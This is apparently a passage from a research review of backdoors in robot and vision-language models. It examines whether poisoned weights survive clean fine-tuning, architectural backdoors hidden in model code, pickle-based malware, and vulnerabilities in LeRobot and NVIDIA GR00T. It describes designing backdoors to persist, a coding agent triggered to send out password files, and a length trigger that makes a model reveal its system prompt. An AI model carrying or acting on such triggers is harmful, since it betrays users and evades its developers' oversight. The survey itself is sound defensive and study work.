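Whether a neuron still responds to the trigger after clean training depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its size. If the weights move in a direction unrelated to the trigger's features, the response stays the same however far they move. A small move along those features, though, could cancel it. Activation shift is closer to a measure of behaviour than weight change is, but when measured on ordinary images it shows only whether a part of the model still treats those images the same way.

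Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about how much each weight matters in *Revisiting Parameter Redundancy in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They compared OpenVLA and π0.5 with the vision-language models they came from, then removed the weights that had changed most or least and ran the policies without retraining. They argue that in one part of the model, the weights that changed most may drive the robot's actions, while in another, the stable weights may be crucial because they connect vision with language. By treating each part differently, they removed 12% to 30% of the weights and kept about 90% of the original performance.

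This doesn't undermine INFUSE's results, because Zhou and colleagues measured what the robot did as well as how far its weights moved. But it means a team can't infer from a large change in the weights that a backdoor is gone.

### Few successes on the real arm

The policy in the Franka experiment performed poorly even without the backdoor. It knocked over the right object in 46% of trials, covered an object with a towel in 24% and put one into a box in 18%. With so few successes, chance has a large effect on the attack success rate.

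Every success rate in this test is a whole percentage, which is consistent with 100 trials per task. If there were 100 trials, the 88.9% ASR for the box task comes from 18 successes without the trigger and two with it, and the true value could be anywhere from just over 50% to about 97%. The trigger clearly has an effect, though. Over the three tasks, the poisoned policy would have succeeded 85 times without the trigger and 16 times with it, while the clean policy would have succeeded 88 times without it and 87 times with it.

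The low success rate creates a second uncertainty, because a real user would keep training a robot that fails seven trials in ten, probably with more demonstrations. That extra clean training might weaken the backdoor further. The LIBERO results suggest that a backdoor can survive in a policy that does its tasks well, but this has not yet been shown for INFUSE on a real arm.

### How different the user's tasks were

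LIBERO-90 is similar to the four suites used for the clean fine-tuning. They all use the same simulator and type of arm, and LIBERO-90 and LIBERO-Long are two parts of a single set of 100 tasks. A policy trained on LIBERO-90 needs only modest changes to learn the four suites, which gives the backdoor a good chance of surviving. Adapting the model to a laboratory with a different arm and different cameras would require larger changes.

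The SpatialVLA test comes closer to that situation. Zhou and colleagues added the backdoor using LIBERO-90, which has a simulated Franka arm, then fine-tuned on Bridge, which consists of real recordings of a smaller arm, the WidowX. Three of the four test tasks again provide little evidence, because the clean model completed only 16.7% to 29.2% of trials. On the fourth, putting an aubergine into a yellow basket, the clean model always succeeded, while the poisoned one succeeded in 96.0% of trials without the trigger and in none with it. This may be the most convincing result in the paper, although it is only one task.

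### Sabotage rather than control

The ASR measures only how often the robot fails its task. In the trigger scene that Zhou and colleagues plotted, clean fine-tuning partly corrected the gripper's path. A partly corrected movement can still miss the object, which counts fully towards the ASR, but it is much less likely to achieve anything the attacker planned. INFUSE is therefore good evidence that sabotage can survive fine-tuning. The closest evidence that an attacker's own task can survive is still *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, which began with a checkpoint already trained on the user's tasks.

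### A reproduction and a related result

Fu and colleagues reproduced INFUSE on OpenVLA while developing a defence. After clean fine-tuning, their poisoned policy completed 92.6% to 98.0% of ordinary trials, depending on the suite. With the trigger in view, it failed all 500 trials on each of the four suites.

This supports the main finding, but the test was probably easier for the attacker than the original. Before any clean fine-tuning, the policy already completed 96.6% of LIBERO-Spatial trials and 99.0% of LIBERO-Object trials. A model poisoned on LIBERO-90 alone would probably not do so well, so Fu and colleagues had probably trained theirs on these suites already. The policy then had little left to learn from clean fine-tuning, so its backbone had little need to change. Fu and colleagues may also have had to rebuild the attack from its description, since Zhou and colleagues still listed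 their code as "Coming Soon" on the project page in February 2026. The two groups' models responded quite differently to the same repair method, which also suggests that the models were not equivalent.

In *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a harmless backdoor was similarly persistent, remaining detectable after others had adapted the model. Developers can use this backdoor to prove that someone has copied their policy. They hide a faint message in the training images. To check a suspected copy, they replace its projector and action head with special versions, and a classifier estimates whether the backdoor is there.

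The check replaces the projector and action head, so the mark must be in the vision encoder or language model, two of the parts that Zhou and colleagues found to be stable. But a classifier trained to find a mark may pick up a trace far too weak to affect how a robot moves. Sun and colleagues' result shows that fine-tuning leaves some history in the backbone, but not that a trigger would still work.

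### The untested step from VLM to robot policy

INFUSE puts the backdoor into a finished VLA, but a team that builds its own policy may start from a general VLM such as PaliGemma. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons such a VLM, trains it into a robot policy on clean data and measures whether the trigger still affects the robot's movements.

There are good reasons to doubt that a backdoor would survive this step. In a driving VLM, 3,000 clean images were enough to remove the football backdoor, and OpenVLA's training used 970,000 robot demonstrations. According to *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026), VLAs also largely lose their original vision-language abilities during robot training. A backdoor that changes a VLM's written answers might disappear along with them.

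An attacker who poisons a VLM would also have to choose its features before the action head exists, without knowing how the head will respond to them. Zhou and colleagues had a particular action head and could train the backbone until its features made that head produce the wrong movement. Without the head, a backdoor can fail to carry over to the policy even if the poisoned weights never change. Liang and colleagues saw a similar failure in most of the poisoned CLIP encoders that they froze and combined with a new classifier.

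Other evidence suggests that much of the VLM does survive robot training. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) compares π0 with PaliGemma. Units inside π0 kept the meanings they had acquired before robot training, although units in every layer also became linked to actions. *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports that policies performed much worse when their networks started from random weights instead of a pretrained VLM's. Robot training evidently builds on what the VLM has learned, and a backdoor might persist among the features the policy reuses.

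An attacker could not rely on the same layers staying stable in every policy. Zhang and colleagues found that robot training changed the first and last layers of OpenVLA's language model considerably and left most of the middle ones fairly stable. In π0.5, the first layer changed least and the next nine changed a great deal. The projector was one of the stable parts when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a finished policy, but its later layers changed noticeably when Prismatic was trained into OpenVLA. The drift that Zhou and colleagues measured therefore can't be used to estimate the drift during that earlier training.

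### Patches made on the original VLM

The closest experiment to the missing one uses adversarial patches instead of backdoors. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed small image patches to confuse a public VLM, then placed them in the camera view of policies descended from it. This tests whether a weakness in the VLM remains after robot training.

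Each patch covered 5% of the image. The table gives average success on the four LIBERO suites, with a patch of random noise for comparison.

| Policy | Original VLM | No patch | Random noise | Patch made on the original VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B | 68.8% | 49.0% | 33.2% |
| UniVLA | Prismatic-7B | 93.1% | 67.6% | 46.0% |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma | 96.6% | 94.6% | 93.6% |

For OpenVLA and UniVLA, random noise alone caused more than half of the loss, but the designed patch added 16 and 22 percentage points, respectively. This added effect depended on making the patch on the pretrained model from which the robot model was built. Patches made on PaliGemma did no more harm to OpenVLA than random noise did. Patches made on LLaVA-1.5, which has a language model similar to OpenVLA's but a different vision encoder, did only slightly more. Some of Prismatic's weaknesses evidently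 survived the training that produced OpenVLA, and they seem to depend heavily on the vision encoder.

On π0.5, the designed patch did hardly more damage than random noise. Pang and colleagues give two explanations. Robot training had changed a large share of PaliGemma's weights, and π0.5's action head corrects a movement over many steps, which may smooth out disturbances. Their experiment can't separate the two. π0.5 may also be hard to disturb with any small patch, since random noise lowered its score by only two points.

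INFUSE casts some doubt on the action-head explanation. Zhou and colleagues also attacked π0.5, and its success rate fell to 8.2% when the trigger was in view. This kind of action head can evidently pass on a trigger's effect when the attacker trained the backbone with that head attached. If π0.5 is protected from a poisoned PaliGemma, the reason may instead be how much robot training changes the backbone.

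Patches are an imperfect guide to backdoors. A patch exploits features that the VLM uses for ordinary pictures, many of which remain useful in robot training and so may survive it. Clean robot data never contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it neither rewards nor directly penalises the policy for keeping its response to that trigger. A backdoor could therefore be either more or less durable than the weaknesses that Pang and colleagues found.

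### Designs that keep more of the VLM

The risk probably depends on how a team uses the VLM. If the team freezes it, as SmolVLA's developers did, the only uncertainty is how the new action module responds to the trigger's features.

*Bring Back Language to Actions* proposes another way to keep the VLM's abilities: merging the weights of the original VLM with those of the finished policy, without further training. If robot training had weakened a backdoor by moving the weights away from their poisoned values, merging would move them part of the way back and could restore the backdoor. No one has tested this, but a team that merges weights should not assume that its earlier clean training still protects it.

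The missing experiment could be smaller than OpenVLA's training. Researchers could put a backdoor into a small open VLM, then train both it and a clean copy on LIBERO demonstrations that never show the trigger. Testing both policies with the trigger in view would show whether the backdoor affected movement. Repeating the training with the VLM frozen, and then with more robot data, would show how much training it takes to remove a backdoor from the backbone.

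## Code and files that travel with a shared checkpoint

The backdoors described so far were all in a model's weights, so fine-tuning might remove them if it changed the right weights. A shared checkpoint also comes with other files, sometimes including the code that defines the model. Fine-tuning doesn't change that code, so a backdoor hidden there can survive even a complete retraining of the weights.

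### What a team downloads

A checkpoint on a hub is a folder of files, the largest of which hold the weights. A configuration file lists the model's dimensions and the type of network, which the software uses to build the network before loading the weights. Processor files specify how to split text into numbered pieces, called tokens, and how to resize and scale images. If the network is a standard type, its code comes from a library already on the team's computer. Otherwise, the folder may include the supplier's own Python code, which runs when the team loads the model.

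Hugging Face's transformers library runs a model supplier's code only if the user switches on the `trust_remote_code` option. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a weak warning because widely used models from Microsoft, Salesforce and others require the option. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-6859* describes a script in InstructLab, a tool for training language models, that always switched the option on, so its users had no choice.

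Many robotics teams use LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source library. A single command can download a base policy from the Hugging Face hub and fine-tune it on a team's own recordings (Hugging Face, *LeRobot v0.6.0*, 2026). LeRobot has its own code for the policies it supports, such as NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, so teams can run them without the supplier's code. But developers can also release policies as plug-in packages without submitting them to the LeRobot project. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* warns that loading a simulated environment from the hub runs third-party Python code.

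A download can therefore cause harm in three ways. A file can run malicious code on the computer that opens it, for example to steal passwords. The model's code can contain hidden behaviour that affects its output. The backdoor can also be in the weights while all the code is harmless, as in BadVLA and INFUSE.

### Files that run code when opened

Many checkpoints use pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include running any Python code. The computer follows the instructions as it reads them, so malicious code near the beginning runs even if the model then fails to load.

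In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious pickle-based models on Hugging Face and named the technique nullifAI. Opening either model started a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged the models as unsafe. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and improved the scanner. The models did not imitate popular ones, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a trial of the method than a finished attack. The files contained ordinary malware, and there was no sign of a backdoor in how either model behaved.

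Malware can also create a behavioural backdoor. In *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits described an attack called Sleepy Pickle, in which a malicious file can corrupt a model already on the user's computer. A team could end up with a tampered policy even though the checkpoint it originally downloaded was clean.

### A backdoor in the model's structure

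An architectural backdoor is in the calculations that a network carries out, rather than in the weights it uses for them. Briglia and colleagues built one for VLMs by adding two things to the model's code. A detector checks whether a trigger word appears in the text input. If it does, the model adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal features at one layer. If F is the part of the model up to that layer and G is the part after it, the altered model computes

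G(F(x) + T(x) × s)

where x is the input, s is the steering vector, and T(x) is 1 if the trigger word is present and 0 if it is absent. Without the trigger, the extra term is zero and the model works like the original. With it, the vector pushes the model towards whatever the attacker chose, such as refusing to answer. The attacker needs no poisoned data and doesn't have to train the model.

Briglia and colleagues describe two ways for the altered code to reach users. A supplier can put it in the same Hugging Face folder as the weights, where it runs when someone loads the model. Or the supplier can offer a Python package advertised as a faster version of a popular model, and a team may install it without noticing because another project depends on it. The researchers tested the Hugging Face method with an altered LLaVA-1.5, which they kept in a private repository.

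The table shows how often the attack produced the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger word was in the question.

| Attacker's aim | Trigger word | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Qwen3-VL (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmless question | "image" | 98.7–99.8% | 100% |
| Call a harmful picture harmless | "image" | 100% | 100% |
| Identify another make of car as a BMW | "car" | 99.8% | 99.1% |

Accuracy without the trigger did not change. But these trigger words are so common that a customer would soon notice the backdoor, since people often use the word "image" when asking about an image. Briglia and colleagues used a less obvious trigger for image generators, a Cyrillic letter that looks identical to the Latin "o".

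The steering vector could also damage the rest of the model's work. In a system that finds pictures matching a description, steering towards pictures of women raised the share of top results showing women from 15.2% to 65.1%, but lowered the share of searches that put the correct picture first from 34.8% to 11.7%. In a robot, a similar vector might make the task fail instead of producing the movement the attacker wanted.

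### Why retraining can leave it in place

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in F and G. The detector has no weights to adjust, and the steering vector is stored as a constant. Even if training could change the vector, clean data would give it no reason to, because

change in s ∝ −T(x) × (error signal at that layer)

and T(x) is zero whenever the trigger is absent. The sticker in *BadNets* kept its effect for a similar reason, but there the user could have retrained the layers that detected it. With an architectural backdoor, training more layers does not help, because the detector isn't in any of their weights.

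Fine-tuning can still change what the backdoor does. G changes during training, so a vector that made the original model refuse a question might have a different effect, or very little, on a robot policy built from that model. Briglia and colleagues did not fine-tune their altered models. They argue that the backdoor would persist because the detector has nothing to train. That is a good reason to expect the detector to survive fine-tuning, but a weaker reason to expect the resulting behaviour to stay the same.

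In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues had already tested backdoor persistence in small image classifiers. When an image contained a tiny black-and-white checkerboard, their detector disrupted the network's later layers. In a ten-class photograph classifier, the checkerboard reduced accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0%, the same as guessing.

They then put the architectural backdoor into a network for German traffic signs and fine-tuned the network on a much smaller set of Belgian signs. The backdoor still worked after many passes through the Belgian signs. For comparison, they ran the same test on two backdoors in the weights. The one made by poisoning the training data, as in *BadNets*, gradually faded, and the one made by editing the weights directly disappeared after one pass.

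In a harder test, Bober-Irizar and colleagues replaced all the weights with random values and trained the networks from scratch to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities, repeating this 50 times for each attack. As expected, this removed both backdoors in the weights, but the architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. In one example, the network identified everyone as Will Smith when the checkerboard was present.

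Some structural backdoors are less durable. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also used an automated search to design backdoored networks, and fine-tuning removed those backdoors within a few passes, except for some with triggers that could not occur in a real image. They explain that if a detector sometimes activates by accident during training, training can adjust the other weights to cancel its effect. In the formula above, this means T(x) is sometimes nonzero on clean data. A lasting backdoor needs a detector that almost never activates on clean inputs and a route to the output that the trainable weights can't block.

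Neither group tested a robot or driving policy. A trigger word could work on a robot that takes new instructions from people, but some driving models may receive the same text every time, so the word would be either always present or always absent. A blue mug would be harder to build into the code as a trigger than exact words or pixel patterns, which a fixed calculation can easily match. Recognising a mug from any angle normally takes a trained network, and adding one would make the alteration larger and easier to notice.

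Because the attack relies on altered code, it is also easier to remove than many backdoors in weights. A team can remove the detector by loading the weights into a trusted copy of the original architecture, unless the supplier's code is the only version. Some suppliers also distribute an exported computation graph, a file that stores the network's calculations along with its weights. A backdoor could be in that graph, so refusing to run a supplier's Python code would not rule one out.

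### Reading the code

Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners, ten of them PhD students, clean and altered versions of the code for two models, Qwen3-VL and the image-text matching model BLIP. The alteration made up about 1% to 1.5% of each file. The participants had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred, without knowing that any of the code might be malicious. Eight chose the altered version of Qwen3-VL, ten chose the altered version of BLIP, and nobody raised a security concern.

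The participants then learned that there might be a backdoor and had five more minutes to find it. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Fourteen people are too few for a reliable detection rate. A real audit would allow more time, but an auditor might have to search an entire repository, while the participants already had the right files.

Software could list every difference between a file and the official version, but someone would still have to work out what each one does. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest looking for a direct connection from the input to the output, which their backdoor requires. Code that passes the raw text to a layer deep inside a VLM would also be worth checking.

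A team can also monitor the model while it runs. Briglia and colleagues measured how a model's features changed from layer to layer and raised an alarm when the pattern differed from that of clean inputs. For Qwen3-VL, the monitor flagged all 500 questions with the trigger and 2.6% of clean ones. For BLIP, it flagged 92.4% of inputs with the trigger and 9.9% of clean ones. Those false-alarm rates could be a problem for a robot, because even at 2.6%, a policy that computed five actions a second would trigger a false alarm about every eight seconds if each check were independent.

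This monitor is hard to compare with other defences. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* reports that no mainstream benchmark includes detailed labels for backdoors in a network's structure.

### Security flaws in robot-learning software

The software that runs a policy can be vulnerable even if the checkpoint is safe. LeRobot can run a policy on a separate server, which receives camera images from the robot and sends back actions. NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a serious flaw in this system. In versions up to 0.5.1, the server and the robot's software both loaded pickle data from the network without checking who had sent it. An attacker who could connect to either one could run code on it.

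A researcher reported the flaw in December 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). The LeRobot team acknowledged it in January and said this part of the code needed an almost complete rewrite. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said security had not been a strong focus because LeRobot was mainly a research tool. Valentin Lobstein of the security company VulnCheck found the same flaw independently and published details in April, when there was still no fix.

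The team planned to fix it in version 0.6.0, which came out on July 7, 2026, but the release announcement does not mention a fix. An entry in another vulnerability database, OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), was updated on July 16 and lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version. The April description already listed 0.5.1 as the last affected version, before 0.6.0 existed, so the OSV entry does not confirm that 0.6.0 is safe.

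NVIDIA's robot software has had similar problems. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in the software for GR00T, the company's family of robot models, that let attackers run code with full control of the computer without logging in. On the same day, the Zero Day Initiative disclosed a second flaw, which let attackers bypass GR00T's authentication. NVIDIA issued an update for both.

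Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists two later flaws. *CVE-2025-33183* (2025) concerns GR00T again, and *CVE-2025-33210* (2025) concerns Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robotics framework. The severity scores below are out of 10, but the LeRobot score uses a newer version of the scale, so it is only roughly comparable with the other two.

| Software | Published | What an attacker could do | Severity |
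|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac GR00T | August 2025 | Run code without logging in | Not given |
| Isaac GR00T | August 2025 | Bypass authentication | Not given |
| Isaac GR00T | November 2025 | Inject code | 7.8 |
| Isaac Lab before 2.3.0 | December 2025 | Run code by supplying malicious data | 9.0 |
| LeRobot up to 0.5.1 | April 2026 | Run code without logging in | 9.3 |

These entries describe weaknesses, not attacks on working robots. heise online's *Security gaps* reports no sign of ongoing attacks on Isaac Lab, though it gives a slightly different number for what is probably the same flaw.

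An attacker who controls the server could install a backdoor in the policy by replacing the weights after the team has checked them, although none of these flaws is itself a backdoor. Control of the server might also let the attacker send the robot commands directly, without a backdoor.

### No documented case in a public robot checkpoint

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a behavioural backdoor in a public robot or driving checkpoint, apart from models that researchers altered for their own experiments. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because nobody appears to have published a systematic search of public robot checkpoints, and the malware scans on hubs are not designed to find hidden behaviour.

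Malware is also easier to recognise than a backdoor in the weights. The two nullifAI models contained readable code that opened a connection to a fixed internet address. A backdoor in the weights contains no such code, and its effects can look like ordinary mistakes. If it caused a few more failures in a robot that already fails often, the robot's operator might never suspect tampering.

### What file checks can prove

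Hugging Face created the safetensors format to avoid the dangers of pickle. A safetensors file contains only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading the weights does not execute a supplier's code. LeRobot can save trained policies in this format. However, the numbers can still contain a backdoor, and other code in the download can be malicious. The LeRobot flaw also shows that a project can use safetensors for its checkpoints and still accept pickle data over the network.

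Hugging Face's malware scanner checks pickle files against a list of dangerous functions. It can't catch a harmful function that isn't on the list, as ReversingLabs points out, so a file that passes the scan may still be unsafe.

A matching hash shows that the team has the same file the publisher listed. A hash listed beside the download offers little protection if someone breaks into the publisher's account, because the intruder can replace both the file and its hash. Hashes can also help identify known malicious files. ReversingLabs published the hashes of the malicious files it found, but these match only exact copies, because changing a single byte produces a different hash.

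A digital signature deals with that problem by using two linked keys. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key:

verify(public key, hash of file, signature) = valid or invalid

Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so a valid signature shows who published a file and that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, provided the publisher has kept the private key secret and the user has the right public key. It doesn't show that the model behaves well.

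| Check | Malicious code in a file | Hidden behaviour in model code | Backdoor in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Prevents it in the weights file | No protection | No protection |
| Malware scan | May catch known methods | Unlikely to help | No protection |
| Hash | Reveals changes if the listed hash is genuine | Same | Same |
| Signature | Reveals changes made after signing | Same | Same |

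Hashes and signatures protect only the files they cover. If a publisher signs the weights but not the code, an attacker can combine the genuine weights with an altered version of the model's code.

Fine-tuning a backbone creates a new file with a different hash, so the backbone's signature does not apply to the resulting policy. The policy's developer can sign the new file, but that signature alone doesn't identify the backbone. The developer would also need to sign a record of the exact files used to build the policy. If someone later discovered a backdoor in a shared backbone, these records would help teams find which of their policies were built from it.

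## Why some backdoors survived clean fine-tuning and others did not

The table organizes the experiments on backdoors in a model's weights by where the attacker put the backdoor and what the user trained afterwards.

| Experiment | Where the backdoor was | What the user trained | Clean data | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets*, traffic signs | Whole network | New upper layers | Swedish signs | 94% | 13% |
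| Yao and colleagues, traffic signs | Lower layers | Last two layers | US signs, 17 classes | – | 100% |
| Ni and colleagues, football | Projector and language model | Probably the same parts | 3,000 images | 65–71% | About 0% |
| *BEAT*, household robot | Language model | Probably the same part | A few training steps | 77.9% | 0% |
| Shuai and colleagues, driving | World model | Action module | Clean driving paths | – | 90.3% |
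| BadVision, captions | Vision encoder | Vision encoder | 30,000 photographs, three passes | 100% | 94.2% |
| *BadVLA*, own test | Projector | The policy | One new LIBERO suite | 98.3% | 93% |
| *BadVLA*, tested by Zhou and colleagues | Projector | The policy | One new LIBERO suite | – | 31.7% |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | Merged LoRA weights | The policy | 5,000 steps on the same tasks | 86.4% | 73.4% |
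| INFUSE | Encoder, projector and language model | The policy | One new LIBERO suite | – | 95.3% |
| INFUSE, first variant | Whole model | The policy | One new LIBERO suite | – | 42.2% |
| INFUSE, second variant | Fast-changing parts, such as the action head | The policy | One new LIBERO suite | – | 10.8% |

A dash means that there is no comparable number. "The policy" covers cases where it is unclear exactly which parts the user trained. In the *BadNets*, *BadVLA* and INFUSE rows, the attack success rate (ASR) uses the task-failure formula. In the other rows, it is the share of triggered images, scenes or trials that produced the result the attacker wanted. Because these definitions differ, the rates are best compared within a row.

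The amount of clean data explains little of why some backdoors survived. Fine-tuning on 3,000 images removed the football backdoor, while three passes over 30,000 photographs hardly affected BadVision. The three INFUSE rows share the same policy and clean data, yet their rates range from 95.3% to 10.8%. The backdoor's location in the model matters a great deal, but it can't be the whole explanation, since BadVision survived training of the part that contained it.

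### What clean training leaves alone

Clean training does not directly penalize a model's response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data, as with the sticker in *BadNets*.

A model with two features is enough to show this. Suppose a robot decides how far to move its gripper to the right by computing

movement = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ is 1 when a bowl is on the right, and x₂ is 1 when a blue mug is in view and 0 otherwise. The correct movement towards the bowl is 1. The attacker has set w₂ to −2, so that the mug sends the gripper left. The robot is not yet well adapted to its task, and w₁ is 0.8. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradients on a clean image are

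gradient for w₁ = (movement − 1) × x₁ = (0.8 − 1) × 1 = −0.2

gradient for w₂ = (movement − 1) × x₂ = (0.8 − 1) × 0 = 0

Each training step subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a learning rate, from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.5, training goes as follows.

| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Movement without mug | Movement with mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −2.00 | 0.80 | −1.20 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −2.00 | 0.90 | −1.10 |
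| 2 | 0.95 | −2.00 | 0.95 | −1.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The robot learns its task perfectly, but the mug still makes the gripper move the wrong way. The slight change in the last column comes entirely from w₁, the weight that the triggered and ordinary movements share.

Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not it has a gradient. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a decay setting of 0.01, both common values, this would shrink w₂ by only about 0.25% over 5,000 steps.

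### When the trigger shares weights with the task

In a real network, few features are exactly zero on all clean images. A blue bowl, for example, might weakly activate the feature that detects a blue mug. Suppose half of the clean images contain a blue bowl and have x₂ = 0.1, while the other half have x₂ = 0. The backdoor now causes a small error on the images with a bowl, and training can reduce that error by moving w₂ towards zero.

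After a few steps, the movement is within about 0.1 of the correct value on both kinds of image, but w₂ takes about 550 steps to halve. A team that stops training once the robot does its job would therefore stop long before the mug lost its effect.

Variety in the clean data also matters. If every clean image contained the blue bowl, training could cancel the bowl's effect by raising w₁ to about 1.20. The error would then be zero, so training would stop changing the weights and leave w₂ at −1.96.

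Clean fine-tuning can also weaken a backdoor in a deep network by changing the later layers that carry the backdoor's response to the output. This probably happened in the INFUSE variant whose attacker trained the whole model.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a more general formula. They define a backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the attacker's output in response to the trigger. After one small step of clean training,

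change in backdoor loss ≈ −(learning rate) × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

The dot product compares the directions of the clean-loss and backdoor-loss gradients. If they are perpendicular, the product is zero and a fine-tuning step leaves the backdoor as it was. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative, so the step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If they point the same way, clean training strengthens the backdoor, even though the data contain no trigger.

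Zhan and colleagues tested three language models with an ordinary backdoor and found that the gradients opposed each other every time. Clean training therefore worked against the backdoor from the start, which we would not expect from the simplest version of the mug example.

Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a robot policy. In *ATAAT*, they trained OpenVLA on clean and poisoned examples together, using an adapted version of BadVLA. The cosine similarity between the clean and backdoor gradients stayed around −0.4, where 0 would mean they were unrelated. The two goals conflict because the model has to produce very different actions for nearly identical images. Such a conflict makes a backdoor hard to insert and should also make it easier to erase. But both groups measured the gradients before any user fine-tuned the model on clean data, and gradient directions can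 change as training continues.

### Evidence from coding agents

Zhan and colleagues tested the whole process on language models that fix software by reading files and issuing commands. The trigger was a short comment in the code, which made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. Acting as the developer, the researchers fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps on 5,000 clean records of agents at work. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and is rewarded for solving them. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of 100 triggered cases in which the agent issued the malicious command.

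| Model size (parameters) | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning then made almost no difference. The reinforcement learning ran for only 150 steps, at a learning rate a hundred times lower than fine-tuning's, so it probably changed the weights much less. It also rewarded the model for solving tasks that contained no trigger. Developers of driving models such as Alpamayo 1.5 have also used further reinforcement learning, but there is no reason to expect that stage to remove a backdoor just because it comes last.

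Training for longer on the same data helped little. Another 3,100 steps reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR from 20% to 17%. From about that point, 800 more steps on the same data left it at 16%, while 3,100 steps on new data reduced it to 2%. This fits the blue bowl example, in which training stops changing the weights once it has removed the errors on its own examples. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* shows a similar pattern in a robot policy, where the backdoor weakened mostly in the first 1,000 steps. But the new data in the coding experiment consisted of failed attempts at tasks, and the two runs differed in length, so novelty may not be the only reason the new data worked better. Zhan and colleagues also don't report whether the agent still performed its tasks well after training on those failures.

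To find out what makes a backdoor last, they built variants of the 7-billion-parameter model that differed in two properties:

- Strength is how high a probability the model gives to the attacker's output before clean training. With the gradient directions roughly constant, the weakest variants had an ASR of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%.
- Compatibility is how far the clean gradient points in the same direction as the backdoor gradient. Among variants of similar strength, a higher value generally meant a higher ASR after fine-tuning, though not in every case.

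Strength may partly explain the football result, since that backdoor was fairly unreliable to begin with. Even backdoors with an ASR of 100% can differ greatly in strength, because ASR measures only whether the attacker's output was the most likely one, not how much more likely it was than the alternatives.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to persist. When Zhan and colleagues prepared the 7-billion-parameter model with both properties in mind, its attack success rate was 74% after fine-tuning, instead of 20%, and 76% after reinforcement learning. They had no access to the developer's data but knew what kind of work the agent would do. The gain was smaller for the other models, which reached 21% and 37% after fine-tuning. The largest model would also have aroused suspicion, because inserting the original backdoor reduced the number of test tasks it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300.

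These agents produce text, and the attacker's command was always the same. A robot has to produce a long series of movements that depend on what it sees, so the percentages probably don't apply to robots. The gradient formula does apply, because robot policies also learn by gradient descent.

### A trigger that clean data can contain

An attacker may choose a trigger that turns up in the user's data by chance. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, with no special word or object. Once the input passes a certain length, the language model reveals its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer.

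The researchers put this backdoor into a model using programming questions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack's success rate on inputs slightly over the threshold fell from nearly 100% to about 40% after the fine-tuning. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor.

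The 40% may understate how well a backdoor can survive trigger-free training. The trigger threshold was 64 tokens, and the news collection includes articles of 100 tokens. Unless Wen and colleagues removed the longer articles, the clean data paired the trigger with correct answers, which would have trained the model against the backdoor.

They also tested the effect of adding such counterexamples during the original poisoning. With 100 clean examples that met the trigger condition, the ASR fell to 78.1% for a backdoor that required one exact length, but was still 94.9% for one that any sufficiently long input could set off. Counterexamples evidently work better against a narrow trigger than a broad one.

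For a robot, the equivalent would be a blue mug that happened to be on the table while the team recorded demonstrations. In the two-feature model, x₂ would then be 1 on some clean images, and w₂ would shrink quickly. This is more likely if the team records varied, cluttered scenes instead of an empty table, but it still depends on luck because the attacker can choose an object that is unlikely to be there.

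### Backdoors in dormant neurons

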